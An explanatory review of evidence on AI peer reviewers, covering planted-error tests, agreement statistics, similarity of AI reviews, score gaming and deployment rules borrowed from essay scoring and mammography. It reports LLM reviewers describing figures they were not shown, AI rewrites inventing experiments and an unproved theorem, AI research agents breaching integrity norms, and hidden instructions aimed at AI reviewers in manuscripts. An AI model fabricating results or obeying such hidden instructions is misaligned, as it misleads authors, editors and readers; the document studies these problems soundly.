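Three studies from late 2026 tested AI systems on papers with planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current LLMs reviewed the articles, two proprietary and two open-weight (models that anyone can download and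 run). *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers.

| Test | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Three trials with people | Human reviewers | 25% to 33% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Litvak | Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% |
| Litvak | Weakest system | 30% |
| Hamroun | Best of four LLMs | 60.5% |
| Hamroun | Worst of four LLMs | 17.0% |
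| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning, general issues only | GPT-5.5 with a structured set-up | 84.4% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning, all errors | Two open-weight reviewing models | 1.7% and 2.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since some planted errors are much easier to find than others. Even so, the best systems found at least twice the share of errors that people found in the earlier trials. Brian and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by planting errors in clinical trial papers and checking whether people or models found more. The models found more, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%, according to Gomenyuk's report for the Russian science magazine *N + 1* (2026). Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that looking for planted ones has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

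The gap between good and bad AI systems is far wider than the gap between AI and people. The two open-weight models at the bottom of the table missed more than 95% of even the most blatant errors in machine learning, the field they had been tuned for. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Code and a specialised system called Skepthical, each working in a structured way, caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. A publisher that bought an AI reviewer based on the best systems' results could easily end up with one that performs worse than a human reviewer.

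The quality of an AI review also depends on the instructions. *FLAWS* (2025) recounts that in the early experiment with thirteen computer science papers, GPT-4 struggled when asked to review a paper and did better when asked to look for errors. A general request for a review produces a summary, some praise and a few suggestions, and the model may not check every equation. This may help explain some of the poor results still reported. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), LLM reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

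Writing a good review and catching mistakes are fairly separate abilities. At Harvard, Claude Opus 4.8's reviews decisively beat those of paid experts, but the model missed 48 of Litvak's 100 errors. A judge comparing two reviews sees the problems each one raises but is much less likely to notice a problem that neither mentions.

Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice that a paper doesn't report how many participants dropped out, a reviewer has to know that it should. People may miss omissions too, but a researcher who has run similar studies has a good idea of what to expect.

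The biggest gap in this evidence is that Litvak did not measure false alarms. This matters because a program that objected to every sentence would find every error. Suppose ten papers in a hundred contain a serious flaw, and an AI catches eight of them but also raises a false alarm on a fifth of the sound papers. It would flag 26 papers, 18 of them sound. The AI would be useful if editors checked each flag, but a journal that rejected papers on the flags alone would do a lot of damage. The direct evidence on false alarms is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 made far fewer incorrect claims than the rapidPeer experts, while the models in the Nature-family study made more than the best human reviewer.

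Planted errors may also differ from those researchers make by accident. PAT's high score on known errors in mathematics and computer science papers is somewhat reassuring on this point. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Some of these concerns may be wrong, but if even half are right, peer review missed many problems.

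### Accept or reject

Decisions are harder to score, because there is no list of the papers a venue should have accepted. Most studies compare AI's decisions with past human ones, which can vary with the committee. NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues.

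In the 2021 experiment, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The disagreement rate usually quoted for that experiment, 23%, is lower because it is a share of all the papers, most of which both committees rejected. If each committee accepted a share *a* of the papers, they disagreed on 2 × 0.506 × *a* of them, and setting this equal to 0.23 gives an acceptance rate of about 23%. The committees were much more consistent about rejections. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only about 15% of the time.

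Raw agreement is misleading when most papers are rejected. If two committees each accept 25% of submissions at random, they will both accept about 6.25% of papers (0.25 × 0.25) and both reject about 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they will agree on about 62.5% without reading any. A program that rejects every paper would match 75% of either committee's decisions. At NeurIPS in 2021, such a program would have matched about 77% of either committee's decisions, which is as often as the two committees matched each other.

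Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Corrected for chance, the two committees' agreement is (0.77 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that rejects everything scores 0. An AI could match this fairly low human baseline while making many decisions that a careful reader would think wrong.

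An AI that disagrees with a committee may be right. If each paper has a correct decision, and each committee independently gets a share *e* of them wrong, the two committees disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the papers. For this to equal the 23% found in the experiment, *e* must be about 13%. A flawless AI would therefore agree with either committee only about 87% of the time, and an AI that agreed more often must be repeating some of that committee's mistakes. The error rate is higher if committees tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes don't produce disagreements.

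*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known source for the claim that AI nearly matches people on decisions. It tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The model's verdicts matched the conference's decisions on 81.8% of papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

The human figure of 83.9% is partly circular, because ICLR's area chairs read the reviews before making the decisions that Sahu and colleagues used to score the reviewers. The AI had no influence on those decisions. Suppose that three reviewers each toss a coin and the majority decides. A given reviewer ends up on the losing side only if both of the others get the opposite result, which happens a quarter of the time. Each reviewer therefore "predicts" the decision with 75% accuracy without reading the paper, while an outsider tossing a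 fourth coin is right 50% of the time. Real area chairs do more than count votes, and real reviewers do read papers, so nobody can say how much of the 83.9% comes from influence. The same caution applies to Baumann and colleagues' comparison of human and AI scores as predictors of acceptance.

A second problem, which favours the AI, is that the 81.8% is the score of a whole simulated committee, in which several AI reviewers with different instructions wrote reviews and an AI meta-reviewer combined them. Individual AI reviewers matched between 46.8% and 71.9% of decisions. A committee should be more accurate than a single reviewer, so the fair human counterpart would be an area chair with a full set of reviews. That comparison can't be made here because the area chair's decision is what counts as the correct answer.

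Sahu and colleagues also used an unusual sample, which included all 593 papers that ICLR had picked for talks or spotlights but only 300 of the 3,115 it had accepted as posters. Talk and spotlight papers therefore made up two thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with a sixth of ICLR's actual acceptances. They are probably easier to tell from rejected papers than a typical poster is. Another 500 papers counted as rejections because their authors had withdrawn them, perhaps often after seeing poor human reviews. With one bias favouring people, another favouring the AI and an untypical set of papers, a gap of 2.1 percentage points is very weak evidence about who decides better.

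The same experiment shows that a reviewer can write highly rated reviews and still be poor at deciding which papers to accept. One AI reviewer, instructed to lean towards acceptance, matched 46.8% of the decisions, fewer than the 54.5% it would have matched by rejecting every paper. Yet when another LLM compared the written reviews in pairs and ranked them on the Elo scale used in chess, this reviewer scored 880 and the average human 540. A conference that chose reviewers by an LLM's ratings of their reports would have preferred this AI reviewer to the average human, despite its worse judgement.

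*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) avoids the circularity by testing a model's verdicts against later publication. GPT-4o, an older model, judged papers from two 2024 finance meetings, and the study checked whether one of the top three finance journals published each paper within two years. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's score was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication, after controlling for the authors' reputations. The whole effect came from its ratings of correctness and exposition; its ratings of originality and significance added nothing, even when it was given a guide with instructions to weigh importance. This is decent evidence that a model's verdict contains real information about a paper. It can't show that the model reviews as well as people, because finance journals keep their referees' reports confidential and there was no human score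 to compare with the model's.

Other tests have found that the verdict depends heavily on the model. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) compared six OpenAI models with human reviewers on 137 manuscripts, of which people had accepted about 67%. Four of the models accepted more than 98%. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about as many as people did but were very poor at picking the same papers, which a venue that checked only the acceptance rate would have missed.

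The models in Hamroun's test were too harsh. Before planting any flaws, Hamroun had them review the 200 articles as published. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, and a verdict that is the same for every paper doesn't help in choosing between them.

Hamroun is too strict in treating the harsh verdicts as errors on the grounds that the articles had already passed review at leading journals. A second NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted, and new human reviewers might have turned down many of these articles too. The lenient model also deserves little credit, because the sample contained no rejected papers, so a program that approved everything would have scored perfectly. The disagreement among the models is more worrying, because an author could get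 a completely different decision depending on which model reviewed the paper.

A fairer test would repeat the NeurIPS experiment with an AI added. One human committee and the AI would each judge the same papers, and their decisions would be compared with those of a second human committee that had seen neither set of reviews. This would show whether AI agrees with people as much as people agree with one another, which none of the studies above shows.

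To establish whether AI or human reviewers make better decisions, researchers would need outcomes that no reviewer controls, and these are scarce. Retractions are one such outcome, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts them at about 20 in every 10,000 papers in 2022, so a journal would have to follow some 50,000 papers to collect 100. Failed replications are more common, but someone has to pay to repeat the work. Mistaken rejections are the hardest to identify, because a rejected paper may succeed elsewhere only after its authors have fixed the problems the first reviewers raised.

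## Diversity of judgement and resistance to gaming

If a journal replaces one of its three reviewers with an equally accurate AI, it loses little and may gain, because the AI probably makes different mistakes from the other two. Replacing all three with the same AI gives the journal roughly one opinion three times. Authors can also test their drafts on that AI before they submit, and changes that raise their score at one journal should work at any other that uses it. So even if each AI review is as good as a human one, decisions could get worse once AI does all the reviewing. King and Worthington, whose AI reviews beat those of paid experts, note that they did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI.

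Baumann and colleagues argue that any automated review must preserve the variety of expert opinion that peer review brings together, and that authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science. In their view, current AI systems fail both conditions and should not write reviews. Even if a system met both, researchers would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes and how much oversight to give up for speed.

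### How alike AI reviews are

To measure variety, Baumann and colleagues turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning and wording of a text. They then computed the cosine similarity, sim, between pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For a paper p with m reviews, the similarity within the paper is

IntraSim(p) = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ),

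where the sum runs over every pair of its reviews. This is just the average similarity between two reviews of the same paper. A second measure, InterSim, is the average similarity between reviews of different papers. If IntraSim is high, a second review adds little to the first. If InterSim is high, the reviews depend less on which paper they are about.

Baumann and colleagues applied InterSim to all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and relied on Pangram's labels to separate the fully AI-generated ones from the rest. They also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers using a prompt adapted from the Agents4Science conference. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

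| Reviews compared | Human reviews (live data include AI-assisted ones) | AI reviews | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.29 |
| Live, different papers, weaknesses and questions only | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| Live, different papers, similar lengths only | 0.471 | 0.480 | 0.14 |
| Simulated, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 1.47 |
| Simulated, same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 | 1.93 |
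| Simulated, different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 3.55 |
| Simulated, different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 | 1.41 |

The effect in live reviews is small but appears in all 21 of ICLR's subject areas. With a d of 0.29, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. AI reviews also tend to be longer, and comparing reviews of similar length halves the effect.

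The simulated effect is far larger, probably in part because every simulated review came from the same prompt. One stock question appeared in Claude's simulated reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of 2,000 live AI reviews, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for other reviews. Reviewers who privately use different chatbots and prompts seem to restore much of the variety in wording. But if a venue ran its own AI reviewer, as AAAI did on nearly 23,000 papers, its reviews would be more like the simulated ones.

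### From similar wording to similar judgement

Two reviews can use the same phrases about different flaws, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings do not measure diversity of argument. The gap widened when they left out the summaries and praise, which suggests that the criticisms are alike too. However, "the paper lacks a baseline" may refer to a different baseline in each review.

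Scores are more direct evidence. Across the 60 papers, GPT's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49, while two human reviewers' scores had one of 0.14. Both models might simply be recognising quality. If that were the whole explanation, each model's agreement with people would predict how much the models agree with each other:

(0.260 × 0.119)/0.137 ≈ 0.23,

where the first two numbers are the correlations of GPT and Claude with human scores and the third is the correlation between humans. About half of the models' agreement is left over, so they seem to share something that human reviewers don't. This could be a common bias or a real merit that people overlook. With only 60 papers, the estimate is also very rough.

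Baumann and colleagues see a practical drawback in AI scores, which predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human scores did. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the AUC was 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for average AI scores. Part of this gap comes from averaging over more human reviews, since the figures were closer, at 0.798 and 0.751, on papers with at least two of each kind. Area chairs also knew which reviews ICLR's detectors had flagged, so they may have discounted those scores. Combining all the reviews predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884, which supports using human and AI reviews together more than it supports excluding AI.

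A venue could try to restore variety by using models from several companies. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Gemini was generally more generous than Claude or OpenAI's model. But a model that adds a point to every score still ranks the papers in the same order.

AI reviewers may become more alike as models improve, so a venue that uses the best models may get the least varied judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

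### Eight reviewers and nine adjudicators

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers as much as other humans did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

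If human errors are independent, the formula for the effective number of reviewers implies that eight models worth 2.4 to 3.0 people have errors that correlate at about 0.24 to 0.33. At that level of correlation, a panel of any size could never be worth more than three or four people. A conference paper usually gets three or four reviews, and an AI review can cost under a dollar, so a venue could get about as much scoring accuracy as it has now for very little money. Adding more models wouldn't improve accuracy much further.

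More worryingly, the eight reviews together missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This figure excludes problems that only the AI found, and some of the human criticisms may have been wrong. In the test on computer architecture papers, by contrast, ten Claude reviews recovered 85% of the human comments. The results may differ because the two studies counted matches differently. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including mixing models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

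Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an example from this preprint. Nine AI adjudicators, acting as area chair, read AI reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the conference. Across the experiment, all nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of submissions when given AI reviews and 5.8% when given human reviews.

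These percentages don't show that the adjudicators were wrong, because even flawless adjudicators would disagree with a committee whenever it made a mistake. The drop to 5.8% doesn't settle whether they were wrong either, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews.

Newsroom America reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with human assessments. Area chairs normally look harder at a paper when reviewers are split and are reassured when they are unanimous. If discussion makes AI reviewers agree without making them more accurate, their agreement is much less reassuring.

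A single AI reviewer can also come close to human scores by avoiding extremes. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on 504 ICLR papers were closer to the human average than another human's were, at 0.882 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 means identical. GPT-5.5, which found the most planted errors in Litvak's test, fell below the human figure, at 0.811. This measure favours cautious scoring, since a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score is never very far from the average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that LLMs used a narrower range of scores than people.

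### The same reviewer at every venue

An accurate enough AI could do without diversity on any single paper, though Baumann and colleagues call diversity a necessary condition. If each human estimate has an error variance of 1, the average of three independent estimates has a variance of a third. One AI with a variance of 0.3 would be more accurate.

The case for diversity is stronger across venues. Suppose that each conference wrongly rejects a sound but unusual paper 30% of the time. If three conferences judge it independently, all three reject it 2.7% of the time. If all three use one AI that always gives the same verdict, they all reject it 30% of the time, and resubmitting is pointless. However, a shared AI does better with bad papers. A flawed paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each venue gets into at least one of three about 49% of the time under independent review, but only 20%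 under the shared AI. So uniformity would block authors who keep resubmitting weak work, but it would also block those whose good work the AI misjudges.

Human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, but Baumann and colleagues argue that people's biases differ and partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data repeat the same ones. They add that nobody can show AI to be less biased without a true measure of a paper's quality, which does not exist. The first argument is convincing where people's biases differ. It is weaker for biases that most people share, such as favouring famous authors, because adding more human reviewers would not remove them.

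### Higher scores without better science

Authors can try to influence an AI reviewer through text that human readers don't see. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, but their presence does not show how many decisions they changed. Most conferences forbid authors to use such instructions and reject papers that contain them, although ICML used hidden text to enforce its ban on LLMs.

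Openly rewriting a paper is harder to police, because authors may legitimately use AI to improve their prose. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 ICLR papers using AI reviews of the originals but no new experiments. They call this "paper laundering". AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

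*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that individual human scores for ICLR papers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 in 2024 and 2025, so the gain is about a quarter of the usual spread. That wouldn't get a terrible paper accepted, but it could matter near the acceptance threshold. If almost every author did it, the ranking might hardly change, and the main losers would be those who refused.

Baumann and colleagues argue that the scientific content of the rewritten papers had not improved, though the papers might have deserved higher scores if they were clearer. On average, a rewrite increased words of emphasis, such as "robust", by 45% and hedging words by 78%. They also inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an experiment with invented results, including its accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem that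 the original had not proved.

This is good evidence that some of the gains were undeserved, since no reviewer should reward an invented experiment. It doesn't show how much of the 0.45 came from fabrication and how much from better writing. The obvious check would have been to have human reviewers score the two versions blind, but this wasn't done. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review an earlier draft of their own paper, and its review included this criticism but still gave the draft 8 out of 10. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a higher score for unchanged science shows that the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but doesn't by itself show whether the new presentation is manipulative or just clearer.

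The automated reviewers in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment overlooked missing support for a critical claim. A reviewer that does this gives authors little reason to run another experiment to support the claim.

People can game human reviewers too, by flattering a likely reviewer's work or, in the worst cases, by forming collusion rings that trade good reviews. Baumann and colleagues argue that a trick that works on one person does not transfer to others, whereas their rewrites raised scores from several models. But some tricks transfer between people, since a confident introduction probably impresses many reviewers. Still, anyone with access to an AI reviewer's model can try ten versions of an introduction on it, which an author can't do with next year's human reviewers. A test on papers written before the AI was introduced will therefore probably overstate how well it works afterwards.

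Better models have not clearly solved this. GPT-5.4, the newest model that Baumann and colleagues tested, still gave higher scores to rewritten papers and was also the most effective rewriter. They accept that future systems might pass both tests, but argue that likely progress is no reason to use a system that fails them today. They want venues to test resistance to manipulation before deployment and to publish the prompts and model versions they use. Publishing the prompts would let outsiders look for bias, but it would also make it easier to practise on the system.

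### AI on both sides

The conditions become harder to meet when AI also writes the papers. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, was the first AI system to get its own research paper through peer review. Nihar Shah and colleagues examined its second version and a similar tool, Agent Laboratory, and found that both could violate norms of research integrity in ways that were not obvious. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may be unable to detect these violations.

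If AI reviewers preferred AI writing, papers written with AI would have an unfair advantage. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* at first seemed to find such a preference in ICLR data from 2024 and 2025. LLM-assisted reviews gave 0.25 points more than human reviews to papers written without much AI help and 0.63 points more to LLM-assisted papers, a difference of 0.38 points.

Controlling for quality showed that LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers because they were kinder to weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. A reviewer who gives every paper a 5, for example, adds two points to papers that deserve a 3 and takes two from papers that deserve a 7. If most AI-written papers deserve a 3, this reviewer will appear to favour AI writing without being able to recognise it. Fully AI-generated reviews compressed scores severely in this way, while people who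 used LLMs were much less lenient.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) offers some evidence of a real preference for AI writing. In a simulation, three different AI reviewers all scored AI-written papers above matched human-written ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%). That gap could easily be due to chance, and choosing the most extreme pairs made disagreement with the AI reviewers more likely. Still, the people clearly did not share the AI reviewers' strong preference for the AI-written papers. Across the two studies, a general bias towards weak papers looks better established than a bias towards AI writing, though either bias would let too much poor AI-written work through.

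A closed loop would form if AI systems wrote papers to suit AI reviewers and later systems learned from the papers those reviewers accepted. Part of this is already measurable. The introductions and abstracts of the 60 papers in Baumann and colleagues' study became more alike after rewriting, with average similarity rising from 0.497 to 0.529 (d = 1.02). If accepted papers then became training data, the next generation of AI reviewers might treat the shared style as a mark of quality.

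Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete loop. Wang and colleagues say this would require tracing particular papers or reviews into a later system and showing that they changed its behaviour. The evidence is much better for the separate steps: AI writes papers at scale, AI reviews them, and rewriting a paper can raise the score AI gives it.

### What changes when people leave

These weaknesses matter more when humans contribute less of the judgement. If one of a paper's four reviews comes from an AI, a rewrite that raises the AI's score by 0.45 points raises the paper's average by about 0.11. If AI writes all four, the average can rise by the full 0.45. A human reviewer might also notice that the methods section doesn't describe the invented experiment. Without human reviewers, another AI would have to catch the omission, and it may have the same weakness.

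A shared AI reviewer could also harm honest papers. A human reviewer who dislikes a particular method can harm the handful of papers they review, and an area chair may notice that the other reviewers disagree. A shared AI with the same bias would apply it to every paper that used the method. If it misjudged 1% of papers, it would affect about 740 of the estimated 73,883 submissions to the three flagship AI conferences in 2026. Those papers could all be of one kind, and area chairs would have little warning because the reviews would all agree.

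## Setting a rule for the transition

If every AI reviewer misjudges a paper in the same way, the venue will find out only if it has planned a check beforehand. Exam boards and medical screening programmes faced this problem earlier. Before they let AI mark essays or read scans, they decided how well it had to perform and how they would test it. Lin and colleagues left open whether AI must match or outperform people before it replaces them. The exam boards and screening programmes mostly required it only to match people, within a tolerance set in advance.

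### Marking essays

Essay marking is the closest precedent, because an essay, like a paper, has no correct score to look up. Many testing programmes follow the guidelines in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who all worked at ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. The guidelines measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a score two points off counts four times as much as a score one point off.

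*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the thresholds in common use. The kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the kappa between two people. The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The 0.70 threshold is used because a correlation of that size means the machine accounts for about half the variation in scores. It is a rule of thumb and is not based on how much harm a wrong score does.

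These thresholds would work badly in peer review. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had a kappa of about 0.34 (weighted and unweighted kappa are the same when there are only two outcomes), so the 0.70 rule would have disqualified both. The 0.10 rule would be too lenient, admitting an AI with a kappa of 0.25 because the human baseline is so low. Casabianca and colleagues also found that the measures can conflict. On one exam question, kappa was 0.86 and the average human and machine scores almost matched, yet the machine scores predicted the typical human rating only 25% better than giving every answer the same average score would have.

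ETS gave the machine more responsibility in stages. The GRE began with check scoring. According to ETS, a person and the machine both mark an essay under this method. If their scores are close, the human score stands, and if not, a second person reads the essay. The machine's score never counts towards the result. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) then made the case for combining the human and machine scores. On the TOEFL, AI and a person both scored every response, with a second person where they disagreed (ETS, 2024). For the 2026 version of the test, the AI engine will score speaking and writing, and human ratings are used to train and oversee it, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements*.

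The evidence for that last step is in Manna (2025), *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*. Two people scored 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses. In writing, the machine's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of the two human scores, while the two people's scores correlated at 0.85 with each other. This comparison makes the machine look slightly better than it is, because the average of two people's scores is more reliable than one person's score. If two raters correlate at 0.85, a third equally good rater should correlate at about 0.88 with their average. In speaking, the machine reached 0.89, where a third person should have reached about 0.97. The machine is therefore close to a human rater in writing and clearly worse in speaking, but a rule that tolerated a drop of 0.10 would pass it on both.

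People still score the TOEFL responses that the engine scores with low confidence, and they review a random sample of the rest. Ren (2026) complains in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* that the manual doesn't make clear whether AI alone scores some responses. IELTS, a rival exam, published this critique, but the complaint seems fair. A peer-review venue that didn't make clear whether AI alone reviews some papers would invite the same suspicion.

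Texas has published a much more complete rule for its school tests. In Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an engine scores every written answer, and some answers then go to people, whose score is final. They go for one of three reasons:

- The answer belongs to a random sample of about 10%.
- The answer is unusual, for instance because it contains many words the engine has not met before.
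- A separate statistical model, which predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human one, puts the answer in the bottom tenth.

The markers don't see the engine's score, so the agency can compare two independent judgements. The agency set thresholds much like those of Williamson and colleagues, and also required exact agreement between engine and human scores to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two people. Every question met these requirements. Of 9.7 million answers, 28.2% went to people. The engine did worse on the low-confidence answers, as expected if the confidence score works.

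### Reading scans

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), report the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore replaced the second reader on lower-risk scans, but a radiologist still read every scan.

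The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The trial's organisers decided in advance that the rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than without it, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of the interval was just below 1.20, so AI passed.

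Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises the 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for two other benefits is better. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Eye screening went further and removed the human reader. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics to test whether AI could detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The preset targets were a sensitivity above 85% (the share of diseased patients it detected) and a specificity above 82.5% (the share of healthy patients it cleared). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the US Food and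 Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it.

However, the confidence interval for sensitivity was wide, from 81.8% to 91.2%, because only 198 participants had the disease. The estimate met the target, but the lower end of the interval did not. In MASAI, the unfavourable end of the interval had to meet the target, which is a much stricter requirement. Organisers should specify in the rule for peer review which of the two must meet the target, or they will be tempted to decide after seeing the result.

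### What peer review lacks

If a radiologist misses a cancer in breast screening, it usually grows and another doctor finds it. The trial followed every woman for two years to count such cases. Peer review has no similar check for mistaken rejections, because a paper's later fate rarely shows whether the first decision was wrong.

The eye-screening trial did not have to wait to check the AI's verdicts. It could compare them with the grades of specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who saw wider and more detailed images than the AI did and were more reliable than an ordinary eye examination. Peer review has no equivalent of those better images, although a group of specialists can spend much longer on a paper than an ordinary reviewer would.

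Essay marking, like peer review, has no later outcome that shows whether a judgment was correct. But it has trained markers, a shared scoring guide and large numbers of answers to the same question. The random check in Texas alone covered more than 900,000 answers. In peer review, every paper is different, and most reviewers have never had to pass a test of how well they review. A peer-review venue would therefore have to create its own standard for what counts as a correct judgment and accept much smaller samples.

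### Defining a task and an error

A rule should cover one task at a time, since performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on another. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is strongest on structured tasks with checkable answers and weak at judging novelty. It concludes that collaboration under human control is still the most credible way to use AI in research. This supports beginning with a narrow task, but it doesn't justify refusing to test one.

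Suppose a conference with 30,000 submissions wants AI to take over part of the early screening. The screening rejects any paper with a flaw that invalidates its main claim, such as a false step in the central proof or an experiment that cannot support the conclusion. The rest go on to full review. AI would not judge whether any paper was interesting.

A decision counts as wrong if it differs from a reference panel's. The panel could consist of three specialists who have far more time than ordinary reviewers, can ask the authors questions and don't know what anyone else decided. It would have the same role as the Wisconsin reading centre. The specialists could still make mistakes, but they should make fewer than ordinary reviewers do.

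The rule needs a separate and stricter limit on mistaken rejections, because a total error count can hide an increase in them. Suppose that human screeners make 3,000 errors on the 30,000 papers, wrongly rejecting 300 and letting through 2,700 flawed ones. An AI that made 1,500 errors of each kind would have the same 10% error rate but would wrongly reject five times as many papers. The limit should be stricter because reviewers may still catch a flawed paper at the next stage, while a rejected paper gets no further review.

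The rule also needs separate tests for diversity and resistance to gaming, because an average error rate measures neither. These are the two conditions that Baumann and colleagues consider necessary.

### Running AI in the shadows

In a shadow evaluation, an AI screens live submissions while people screen them as usual. The organisers store the AI's verdicts where nobody involved in the decisions can see them, so its mistakes don't harm authors. Afterwards, the reference panel determines which verdicts were right.

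Papers currently under review are better for the trial than old ones, because a model may have seen an old paper's reviews or published version in training. The organisers should also fix the model, prompt and method of analysis before they start. The exam provider LanguageCert was similarly cautious when it compared its automated marking with examiners' marking of 2,394 real candidates. It treated the results as a basis for further validation.

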